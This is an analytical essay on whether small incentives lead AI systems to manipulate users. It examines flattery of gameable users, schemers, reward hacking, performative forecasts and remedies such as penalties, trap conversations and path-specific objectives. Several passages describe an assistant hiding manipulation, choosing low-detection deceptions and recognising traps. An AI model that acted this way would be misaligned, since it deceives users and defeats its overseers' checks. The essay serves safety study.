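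The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users came back more often the more they liked what they saw. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit such an incentive. The simulation can't establish how strong the effect would be on a real platform, because the researchers wrote the rules for how articles change users.

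*Context swapping*, tested as a remedy, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in both simple tests, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation, where the copies diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

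These experiments are from 2020 and use tiny models. Nobody seems to have repeated them with the methods companies now use to train language models, although experiments with language models that learn from user feedback address a similar worry more directly. The point about training methods doesn't depend on the size of the models, however. The hidden incentive in the prisoner's dilemma also wasn't small. Constant cooperation was worth half a point per round more than constant defection, as much as the immediate gain from defecting. So an incentive isn't necessarily small just because a system doesn't act on it.

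### How an inert incentive becomes active

Something similar could happen to the assistant that only imitates human advisers. Suppose its developers produce 20 versions, one of which flatters gameable users while the others are equally good and honest. The company then releases the version with the most thumbs-up. If it tests each version in 1,000 conversations, it picks the manipulative one about one time in eight, compared with one in 20 by chance. With 26,000 conversations per version, it picks the manipulative one about four times in five. Nobody wanted a manipulative assistant, and the training hasn't changed, so the pressure comes entirely from the company's choice of which version to keep.

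Results under weak optimization pressure are a poor guide to results under stronger pressure, because the proxy and the true objective may well improve together at first. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on imperfect proxies in small artificial environments, raising the pressure step by step. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true objective improved at first and then got worse. They generated the environments and rewards at random, so the figure is little help in estimating how often this happens with real products. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports sudden shifts in behaviour as models grow, with the proxy score rising while true performance falls. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, warn that a proxy can show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization but fail once optimization is strong enough.

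A small incentive can therefore have no effect while there are few ratings, searches are short, scorers are inaccurate, or the training method hides it. But developers change all of these when they try to improve a product, often without thinking about manipulation. An assistant that ignores a gain of 0.008 today may act on it after an update that changes neither its objective nor its users.

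## The argument that a small incentive is enough

The case for disregarding the size of an incentive fits into a short argument. For the assistant that collects thumbs-up, it runs as follows:

1. Manipulating gameable users raises the assistant's score.
2. The assistant can find a way to manipulate them and carry it out.
3. Manipulating them costs the assistant less than it gains.
4. The assistant picks the option that scores highest after costs.
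5. So the assistant manipulates its gameable users.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the size of the gain matters only in comparison with the cost. A gain of a millionth of a thumbs-up is enough if the cost is a billionth. (The gain here is the extra score before costs. Incentive size, by contrast, is what remains after subtracting any costs that show up in the score.)

People who make this argument usually have very capable systems in mind. A more capable system is more likely to find a manipulation that works, and can usually carry it out with less effort. Stronger optimization pressure also brings a system closer to always picking the highest-scoring option. The argument therefore gets stronger as systems improve, but how much stronger depends mainly on how much less effort manipulation takes.

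### From a small gain to a large harm

The assistant's manipulation doesn't necessarily hurt people, but the argument becomes worrying once we see that the system's gain and the harm to people are separate quantities. Suppose a gameable user describes a bad plan and asks what the assistant thinks of it. As before, the user gives an honest answer a thumbs-up half the time and a flattering one 90% of the time.

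| The user's plan | Assistant's gain from flattery | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the kitchen orange | 0.40 | a weekend |
| Put all their savings into a friend's restaurant | 0.40 | the savings |
| Stop taking heart medication | 0.40 | their life |

The score doesn't depend on the right-hand column. If every gameable user were asking about heart medication, the average gain over all conversations would still be 0.008.

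Suppose the assistant has ten million conversations a day. Manipulating the gameable 2% of users means 200,000 manipulative conversations, which produce 80,000 extra thumbs-up and raise the company's total by about 1%. If only one user in a million were gameable, there would be ten manipulative conversations a day. They would produce four extra thumbs-up, far too few for anyone to notice, but any of those conversations could be the one about the medication.

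The kitchen example shows that a small gain doesn't imply a large harm either. It follows only that we can't infer the size of the harm from the gain alone. The two can still be linked, and the opposing view relies on conditions under which a limit on the gain also limits the harm.

### Bostrom's paperclip counter

The best-known example of a tiny gain leading to extreme behaviour is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligent agent has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It gains nothing from making more, which makes the goal look much safer than making as many as possible, but it can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly. *Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group on the book, summarizes a version with ten paperclips, in which the agent has apparently made all ten but always values becoming more certain of that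 over stopping. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, and after a careful count it puts the probability of success at 0.999999. Because its goal is bounded, it can gain at most another 0.000001 in expected utility, but the bound doesn't limit what it will do for that gain. If it could halve the remaining doubt by turning a mountain into counting machines, it would gain 0.0000005, while stopping would gain it nothing. As long as using the mountain doesn't lower its expected utility in some other way, it starts digging, and afterwards it faces the same choice about the next mountain.

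*Chaining the evil genie*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of goal. It argues that an AI that has a paperclip factory and wants to build exactly one paperclip has no reason to subjugate humanity, because it already has the machine it needs. The expected utility of subjugating humanity is close to infinite with an unbounded goal, but a bounded goal caps it at a small number.

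The two sides agree that the gain is small, so they must disagree about the expected loss. Suppose seizing the mountain carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that people switch the agent off and melt down the paperclips. The expected loss is then 0.00001, ten times everything the agent could still gain, so it does better to stop. It keeps digging only if that chance is below one in two million. Bostrom's agent is a superintelligence that nobody can effectively resist, so the example assumes a chance that low from the start. It shows what a maximizer does when the expected loss is practically zero, but it isn't evidence that the loss will be that small.

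The agent also has no other use for the mountain. If it had a second goal that required the same rock, counting would leave less rock for that goal. A deadline helps too, because if the goal is to have a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded.

### Does the assistant pick the highest-scoring option?

As long as the assistant can recognize gameable users, manipulating them raises its score. The next doubt is whether it will do so.

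Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that "reward is not the optimization target". In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system, strengthening whatever behaviour came before it. This works even if the system doesn't have reward as a goal, and nothing guarantees that it will develop that goal. An assistant that received thumbs-up ratings for helping people may just have acquired a habit of helping people. If it never tried flattery during training, the training could not have strengthened flattery, even if flattery would have scored higher.

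This is a good objection to the assumption that a trained system looks for the highest score in every situation, but the argument does not depend on it. It is enough that training strengthens manipulation when it occurs. An assistant that talks to millions of people will flatter some of them by accident, and where this gains 0.40, a few gameable users are enough for the advantage to show. Turner's point is more reassuring about manipulations that the assistant is unlikely to stumble on, such as a plan that works only if the assistant carries out ten steps in the right order.

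The assistant might also hold values that conflict with a high score. If its developers have trained it to be honest, and it treats a dishonest answer as a loss of 0.50 of a thumbs-up, it will turn down a gain of 0.40 from lying. Unlike most deterrents, this one doesn't automatically weaken as the assistant becomes more skilled, because getting better at lying doesn't necessarily make it mind lying less. But further training on thumbs-up could weaken its honesty, since every flattering answer that goes undetected and earns a thumbs-up reinforces flattery.

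Some evidence suggests that language models don't use all their persuasive ability by default. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for one side with models that simply discussed the topic. The models told to argue clearly moved people towards their side. The informational conversations had no measurable effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter. A training signal that rewards changing people's minds could bring out the same ability that the instruction did.

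Developers can also design systems not to pick the highest-scoring option. For a system that does pick it, or comes close, whether a small gain is enough depends on the downsides of pursuing it.

### Effort, reasoning and lost opportunities

A manipulative answer may take more effort than an honest one, but only the extra effort matters, since the assistant has to write a reply anyway. Flattery is hardly longer than criticism. Elaborate deception takes more effort because the deceiver has to invent details and keep them consistent, while an honest speaker can rely on what happened.

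In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimated how much computation a particularly demanding kind of deception would use. He defines a *schemer* as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. It has to work out that performing well serves its goals, and keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. Carlsmith considers a network that can take fewer than 10,000 consecutive steps of computation per input. If the decision to perform well takes ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into scoring well. Carlsmith calls the estimate hazy, and it leaves out the checking.

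Whether a 0.1% loss in score, such as from the effort of profiling users, is large depends on how often the system incurs it. If profiling lowers the assistant's score by 0.001 in every conversation, manipulation raises its average score only when more than one user in 400 is gameable. Bostrom-style arguments about one-in-a-million gains therefore apply only to a system that can identify its opportunities with almost no effort.

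How much effort deception takes also depends on whom the system is trying to deceive. Carlsmith gives the example of an adult playing with children at Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles. Keeping up a lie takes little effort when the other side is much less sophisticated. He suspects that people who expect deception to be easy are picturing a similar gap between AI systems and the people overseeing them.

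He adds that a difference of 0.1% could easily disappear in the noise of training, and that how early the developers stop may matter more. This weakens both sides of the argument. If training is too imprecise to penalize a loss of 0.001, that loss won't keep the system honest. But the same training is also too imprecise to reward a gain of 0.001, so the system won't learn a manipulation worth that little either.

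A system that manipulates may also have to give up a good honest option. This can be the largest drawback for a recommender that has to choose between an appealing post and one that stirs up opinions. The assistant's gain of 0.40 already accounts for this loss, because it is the difference between the flattering answer and the honest one.

### How cheap persuasion has become

Recent experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people and how much work it takes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human who tried to win them over. In the main comparison, elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about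 a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After allowing for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The AI therefore gains its persuasive advantage with almost no effort.

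Persuading people with facts isn't necessarily manipulative, since they may be glad to have learned them. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up. In such conversations, listeners' reactions give a system little reason to avoid saying false things.

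In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers, who earned £140 an hour for the task, raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers found no effect on a new donation. This fading limits how much a single conversation can change someone's beliefs, but it does little to protect users from an assistant optimizing for a thumbs-up, because the effect only has to last until the user gives the rating.

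How cheap persuasion is also depends on what one counts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that a political campaign would pay $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by chatbot, against $100 with conventional advertising. Running the model cost only about $0.05 per conversation. Nearly all the rest went on getting people to talk to it: $199.74 of advertising on Meta's platforms produced just 55 conversations. (The comparison with advertising is fragile. Chen and colleagues assumed that real adverts work 1% as well as adverts in their survey experiments, the lowest of 12 expert estimates. With the median estimate of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and beat the chatbot easily.)

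Recruiting people is the main obstacle for a campaign, but an assistant with millions of users doesn't have to do it because people already consult it every day. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, as Chen and colleagues assumed, and the only expense is $0.05 per conversation to run the model, each changed mind costs $1. However, the participants in both studies had agreed to take part in a survey or a chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't choose such a conversation may react differently.

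All these sums are costs to whoever pays for the conversation. They discourage the assistant from manipulating only if they lower its score, and an honest reply costs the company about as much to generate as a manipulative one. A developer could discourage persuasion by sheer volume by lowering the assistant's score for length, but this would do little against flattery, which fits into a sentence.

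### Detection and penalties

If effort costs little, the main remaining deterrent is the risk of a penalty. Suppose a manipulative answer gains the assistant $G$, its developers detect the manipulation with probability $p$, and they then impose a penalty $L$, measured in thumbs-up. Manipulation has an expected value of $G-pL$ compared with honesty, so the penalty deters it if

$$pL>G.$$

With a penalty of 10, deterring a maximizer requires a detection probability above 4% if the gain is 0.40, and above 0.4% if the gain is 0.04. The table shows what a maximizer does as detection becomes less likely.

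| Detection probability | Expected penalty | Gain of 0.40 | Gain of 0.04 | Gain of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | honest | honest | honest |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | manipulates | honest | honest |
| 0.05% | 0.005 | manipulates | manipulates | honest |
| 0.005% | 0.0005 | manipulates | manipulates | manipulates |

Suppose a more capable assistant hides its manipulation so well that the detection probability falls from 5% to 0.5%. It now manipulates for the gain of 0.40 but still not for the gain of 0.04. A smaller gain outweighs the expected penalty only at a lower detection probability. So the size of an incentive matters until the expected penalty is close to zero, and the claim that any gain is enough is accurate only at that point.

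Whether the penalty deters the assistant depends on the assistant's gain in the conversation where it risks the penalty, so the average gain of 0.008 can be misleading. A gain of 0.40 with 2% of users and a gain of 0.008 with every user have the same average, but deterrence requires a detection probability above 4% in the first case, while 0.08% is enough in the second. Developers of two products with the same average incentive can therefore need detection probabilities that differ by a factor of 50.

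How low detection can go depends partly on the developers. If they check one conversation in ten and recognize half of the manipulation they look at, they detect 5% of it. If the assistant becomes so subtle that they recognize only one case in 20, detection falls to 0.5%, but they can restore it to 5% by checking every conversation. They can't offset any further drop in recognition this way. They can also set traps, such as simulated users who look gameable and whose conversations are certain to be checked. If one apparent opportunity in 20 is a trap and the assistant can't tell which, detection stays at 5% or above, however well the assistant fools real people. The traps stop working once it can recognize them. Carlsmith compares a schemer under heavy oversight to someone planning a theft in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into crime. Such a person would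 have to choose the moment very carefully, which would be a burden in itself.

A maximizer also chooses which manipulation to attempt. If the penalty for being caught is 10, crude flattery that gains 0.40 at a 5% risk of detection has an expected value of −0.10. Leaving out an awkward fact might gain only 0.30, but at a 1% risk it has an expected value of +0.20. Developers who measured only how often they detect flattery would conclude that manipulation has a negative expected value, while the assistant would still leave out awkward facts. They would need the detection rate for the manipulation with the best combination of gain and risk, and that manipulation is likely to be one they haven't thought of.

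Increasing the penalty to make up for poor detection also penalizes honest answers, because detectors flag some of them by mistake. If they flag an honest answer with probability $f$, its expected penalty is $fL$, and the condition for deterrence becomes $(p-f)L>G$. Suppose developers flag 0.5% of manipulative answers and 0.4% of honest ones. Deterring a gain of 0.40 then requires a penalty of more than 400. At 400, each honest answer has an expected penalty of 1.6 thumbs-up, more than it can gain in reward, so the assistant would do best to avoid saying anything of substance.

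### Leaving the system little to gain

Developers can also reduce what a system stands to gain from misbehaving by giving it most of what it wants as long as they don't catch it doing so. This is feasible if satisfying the want takes few resources. For example, developers can give a system a high score just by writing down a large number.

Suppose the assistant wants a high score, and its developers set the score to zero whenever they catch it manipulating. With a gameable user, honesty scores 0.50 on average and undetected manipulation scores 0.90. Manipulation then has the higher expected score unless the developers detect more than 44% of it. Now suppose they guarantee a score of 0.95 for any conversation in which they detect no manipulation, and let the user's rating determine only the remaining 0.05. Honesty now scores 0.975 and undetected manipulation 0.995. By manipulating, the assistant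 could gain only 0.02 and would risk losing the 0.975 it could get by being honest, so detecting about 2% of manipulation is enough to make honesty the better choice.

The guarantee changes the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. This makes the size of the incentive matter a great deal, but only for a system that believes its developers will keep their word. A system that expects them to withdraw the guarantee later has less to lose by manipulating now.

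The guarantee also weakens the incentive to be helpful. A clearer style of explanation that used to be worth 0.05 is now worth 0.0025, so a system that cares mainly about its score may stop making the effort. This may not matter if the assistant also helps people for other reasons, and those reasons could even influence it more once it has little to gain from higher ratings.

A more basic limitation is that the developers have to know what the system wants. It may have reasons to hide this, for instance if it expects them to train the want away. It may also want something hard to grant, such as lasting control over its own future, which no guaranteed score will satisfy. If so, satisfying the wants that are easy to grant could make things worse, because the system would then have only the hard one left to act on. A system that can avoid detection altogether still manipulates to gain the remaining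 0.02.

### Removing the incentive instead of shrinking it

If any positive gain is enough once manipulation takes almost no effort, halving the gain won't stop a sufficiently capable system from manipulating. Designers usually conclude that they should remove the incentive altogether, so that manipulation no longer raises the score. Farquhar and colleagues do this with path-specific objectives, which calculate the score with a protected variable, such as the user's opinions, held at its default value.

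Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for what they call *delicate* parts of the environment, which are vulnerable to deliberate influence and hard to specify a reward for. Political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users ought to have, so rewarding the right ones is not an option. The method only requires that the system has nothing to gain from changing users' beliefs.

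A toy example shows how the path-specific objective differs from a penalty. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns it 1 point. The short way earns 10 but is blocked by a person, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent would push. A penalty of 11 for pushing would stop it, since 10 − 11 is less than 1. But if the ice cream were worth 20 points, the agent would push despite the penalty, because 20 − 11 is 9. The penalty therefore has to grow with the incentive. Under the path-specific objective, the agent's score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, where the short way earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to push however many points the ice cream is worth. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short way, because it responds to changes in the protected variable but doesn't try to cause them.

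Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built to study hidden incentives. Users' interests changed more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The researchers tried three ways to estimate what the interests would have been without the system's influence: simulating a recommender that picks articles at random, applying a simple rule for how interests develop, and freezing them at their initial values. All three worked about equally well. Even inaccurate estimates remove the incentive as long as they are independent of what the system does, because then nothing it does to users' real interests can change its score.

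Interests still drifted. People in the simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that picked articles at random changed their interests somewhat. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do damage. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter attempts to influence them from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. They give the example of a user whose most interesting content would also radicalize them, which a recommender would still show even with no incentive to radicalize anyone.

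The method also depends on the diagram, for which designers have to decide which variables exist, which are delicate and which arrows connect them. Farquhar and colleagues list these decisions among the practical difficulties of the method. Suppose the assistant's designers calculate its score with users' moods held at their default, which cuts the path from replies through mood to ratings. Replies may also affect how competent users believe themselves to be, and people who can't spot the mistakes in an answer are more likely to approve of it. If the diagram omits that variable, the objective still rewards the assistant for influencing ratings through it.

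Suppose the omitted path is worth 0.01 of a thumbs-up per conversation, where the path through mood was worth 0.40. The designers believe they have removed the incentive, but they have only reduced it by a factor of 40, to a size they don't know. Whether the assistant uses the omitted path still depends on the expected penalty. With a penalty of 10, the designers would have to detect more than 0.1% of this manipulation to deter it. That is much less than the 4% they needed before, but this kind of manipulation isn't in their diagram.

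## The argument that small magnitudes limit the harm

People who think small incentives stay harmless can accept that a capable assistant will manipulate its gameable users for an extra 0.40 of a thumbs-up and still expect little harm. But the small gain doesn't limit the harm by itself, so they need a premise that ties the harm to one of four things being small: the error in the proxy, the system's influence over people, the weight the system gives to its score, or the damage a single decision can do. All four premises support valid arguments, but greater capability makes each harder to maintain.

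### A proxy that is nearly right about everything

Call the difference between a policy's proxy score and its true value its *discrepancy*. Let $P(\pi)$ be the proxy score of a policy $\pi$ and $V(\pi)$ its true value, measured on the same scale. Suppose the two differ by at most $e$ for every policy available to the system. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy by the proxy and $\pi^*$ the best by the true objective, then

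$$\begin{aligned}V(\hat\pi)&\ge P(\hat\pi)-e\\&\ge P(\pi^*)-e\\&\ge V(\pi^*)-2e.\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use the limit on the discrepancy, and the second holds because no policy has a higher proxy score than $\hat\pi$. With $e=0.01$, the system loses at most 0.02 of true value compared with the best it could have done.

The proof doesn't depend on how the system finds $\hat\pi$, so the bound holds however strong the optimizer is. A weaker optimizer that only gets within $\delta$ of the highest proxy score has a worse guarantee, because it can lose up to $2e+\delta$. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for agents that plan with a learned world model, which predicts what their actions will lead to. The proxy here is the return that the model predicts for a plan.

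The factor of 2 is the best possible without further assumptions. Suppose an honest policy has a true value of 0.70 and a manipulative one 0.68, but both score 0.69 on the proxy. Each score is off by 0.01, and a system that breaks the tie in favour of manipulation loses 0.02. The guarantee therefore allows the system to pick the worse policy if the other is only slightly better. A proxy lead of 0.008, like that of the selective policy, is also too small to show which policy is truly better. That would take a lead of more than 0.02.

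The argument needs the discrepancy between the proxy and the true value to be small, and a small incentive doesn't make it small. For example, the assistant that manipulates only its gameable users scores 0.704, against 0.696 for honesty. If the proxy is exactly right about honest answers, the size of the discrepancy depends on what a manipulated conversation is truly worth.

| True value of a manipulated conversation | True value of the selective policy | Its discrepancy | Loss compared with honesty | Gain in proxy score |
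|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.695 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0.686 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| −5 | 0.586 | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.008 |

In each row, the loss equals the discrepancy minus the gain. More generally, when an optimizer switches from one policy to another, the loss in true value equals the increase in discrepancy minus the gain in proxy score. So for a given increase in discrepancy, a *smaller* gain means a larger loss.

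The loss also stays small if manipulation is rare and no single case can do much damage. If the assistant manipulates 2% of conversations and can't lower the true value of any of them by more than 1, the average loss is at most 0.02. The last row exceeds this limit because each manipulation lowers the true value by far more than 1. But an average loss of 0.02 might mean that every user gets slightly worse answers or that one user in 50 loses everything the conversation could have given them.

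The theorem requires $e$ to cover "every policy available to the system", and which policies are available depends on the system's capability. When an assistant learns to recognise gameable users, it can manipulate only those users, so $e$ has to cover that policy too. The theorem remains true, but the old value of $e$ may no longer apply.

Longer tasks can also increase the discrepancy. According to Zhu and colleagues' formulas, a planning agent that misjudges the reward of each step by up to a fixed amount can accumulate an error proportional to the number of steps. Mistakes about what each step leads to can add up faster, because they also distort the value of everything that follows. The upper bound on this second kind of error is 110 times as high for 100 steps as for 10, although the total reward at stake is only ten times as large.

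### Accuracy on tested behaviour

A company could check how accurate thumbs-up ratings are by having experts review a sample of ordinary conversations. This would give the average error for the answers the assistant gives now, but the bound depends on the largest error for anything the assistant could do, which may be much larger.

Suppose the scorer overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point and is exactly right about the rest. Its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is 0.01. A company that mistook this for a limit on the error of every answer would expect to lose at most 0.02 points. But if the assistant generates 10,000 candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is overrated. If an overrated answer scores highest, the assistant returns it and may lose up to a full point.

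Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that this can happen quite generally. They measure a reward model's error by its average square over answers from the original language model, and prove that the worst-case loss from best-of-$n$ sampling has a part that grows with

$$\sqrt{n}\,\times\,\text{root-mean-square error}.$$

The square root arises because, for a given mean squared error, rarer errors can be larger. An error of 0.1 in one answer out of 100 contributes as much to the mean square as an error of 1 in one answer out of 10,000. With 100 times as many candidates, a search can therefore find errors ten times as large. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow this fast, apart from logarithmic factors. They add that, in practice, developers may have no way of knowing the $n$ beyond which answers get worse.

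Training raises the same difficulty as search. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error that matters after training by combining the reward model's error on its training data with a factor for how far the trained system's behaviour has moved from those data. Even if the reward model's error on its training data is small, the guarantee can be weak because the behaviour has moved too far from them.

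In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) considered defining an acceptable proxy as one whose error never exceeds a fixed limit, but decided against it. They found that in many realistic cases the proxy's error can be arbitrarily large in some situations. They studied five simulated tasks, including traffic control, insulin dosing and training a language model on learned preferences. In all five, the proxy was correlated with the true objective as long as the system behaved in ordinary ways, but training a system to maximize the proxy without restriction left it doing worse on the true objective than before.

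In the traffic task, for instance, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is short commutes. The two agree for normal driving. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps stood still. Measured by commuting time, the result was about 25 times worse than under the ordinary driving policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so no test on ordinary driving would have revealed how poorly average speed measures performance when cars do this.

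None of this refutes the uniform bound. The bound applies fully when people can check every option, as with a system that chooses among 20 approved replies. Nobody can verify that it holds for an assistant that can write any text.

### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Even if the proxy rewards manipulation, the system may have too little influence on people to change much. Researchers have worked out this case in detail for an *oracle*, an AI that makes predictions but takes no other actions, so it can influence the world only through what it predicts.

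A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a score based on the reported probability and the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if an honest report is the only one that maximizes the expected score. The quadratic rule is one example. For a yes-or-no question, its score is 1 minus twice the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Proper rules reward honesty only on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

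The assumption fails if people read the forecast and act on it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that proper rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in the same model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studied how wrong the forecast with the highest expected score can be. In that paper, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public. With a smooth scoring rule, and under mild assumptions about how the world responds, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

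The forecaster has something to gain because predictable events pay better. Under the quadratic rule, an honest report of 80% earns 0.68 on average, while an honest report of 90% earns 0.82. If a bolder forecast makes the event slightly more certain, the forecaster may earn more by exaggerating. Let $L$ be the limit on its influence, so that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the real probability by at most $L$ points. For a yes-or-no question, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive for the quadratic rule comes to

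$$|\text{reported}-\text{real probability}|\;\le\;L\times|\text{reported}-0.5|.$$

The error therefore cannot exceed $L/2$. The next table applies the rule to an event whose honest forecast would be 80%, assuming that the real probability changes linearly with the forecast.

| Influence $L$ | Best-paid report | Real probability after the report | Error | Gain over the honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
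| 0.01 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 points | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 3.4 points | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 86% | 14 points | 0.04 |

Limited influence does limit the harm here, if harm means inaccuracy, but the forecaster's gain is a misleading guide to the size of the error. Between the second row and the first, the error falls by a factor of about 11 and the gain by a factor of about 120. Someone who dismissed the second row because the forecaster gains only 0.002 would overlook an error of more than three points.

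For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the influence can do better by choosing a different rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some scoring rule makes the error as small as one likes, whatever the value of $L$. But they also prove that any such rule must make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, and that this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With the rules they use in the proof, halving the permitted error squares the imbalance, so a ratio of 1,000 to 1 becomes a million to 1. An AI trained on such a rule might hardly learn to predict at the probabilities where accuracy matters little.

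With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this. For any given influence, there is some error that no proper rule can rule out, and for small $L$ this error is at least proportional to $L$. Reducing the influence still reduces the possible error.

In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues randomly generated ways the world could respond to a forecast and calculated the highest-scoring report for 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the real probabilities was 0.10, where 0 would be perfect. The forecast's influence on the world was a weak predictor of the error, with a correlation of 0.31, and the upper limits on error based on influence alone were usually far above the actual errors. These simulations are toy models, so they don't measure how much influence real forecasts have.

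An accurate forecast can also be harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. A forecaster can give any of these honestly, and a scoring rule may give a higher score to the one that ruins the bank. This can't happen if $L$ is below 1, because then only one forecast is self-fulfilling.

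$L$ depends on the audience as well as the oracle. A forecaster whom nobody reads has no influence, but if an oracle becomes known for its accuracy, more people act on its predictions, and $L$ increases. So the condition that makes an early version safe may fail for later versions because they are more accurate.

Designers can train a forecaster without rewarding it for its influence on outcomes. They can hold the outcome probabilities fixed at what the last forecast produced, adjust the forecast to match them, publish it and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle on a self-fulfilling one that depends on the starting point. The forecaster doesn't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts to improve its score, but nothing steers it towards a good one.

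### A system that partly shares the designers' aims

So far, the system has optimized only its proxy score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that gives a weight of $\lambda$ to the evaluation and $1-\lambda$ to its designers' objective. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the designers measure.

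Suppose an assistant can make its answers pleasant, which the evaluation measures, or check its facts, which it doesn't. The designers value both equally, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Pleasantness then counts fully for the assistant, because both the evaluation and the designers reward it, while fact-checking has a weight of only 0.9. Suppose also that quality grows with the square root of effort, so that doubling the quality takes four times the effort. The assistant then maximizes

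$$\sqrt{e_1}+0.9\sqrt{e_2},$$

where $e_1$ is the effort it puts into pleasantness and $e_2$ the effort it puts into checking. The best split is in the ratio of the squared weights, 1 to 0.81, or about 55% to 45%. By the designers' own standard, the answers are only 0.14% worse than with an even split.

| Weight on the evaluation | Effort on pleasantness / checking | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|
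| 0.01 | 50.5% / 49.5% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 55% / 45% | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 61% / 39% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 80% / 20% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 99% / 1% | 23% |

Near the even split, moving a little effort from checking to pleasantness gains almost as much quality as it loses. For small weights, the loss therefore grows with the square of $\lambda$, and these figures are the same for every budget. Wang and Huang prove that under their assumptions the agent always loses some true value whenever $\lambda$ is above zero and part of the work is unmeasured, and they conclude that reward hacking is inevitable. But, like the path test in influence diagrams, this result shows only that the effect isn't zero, and in the example the loss is tiny.

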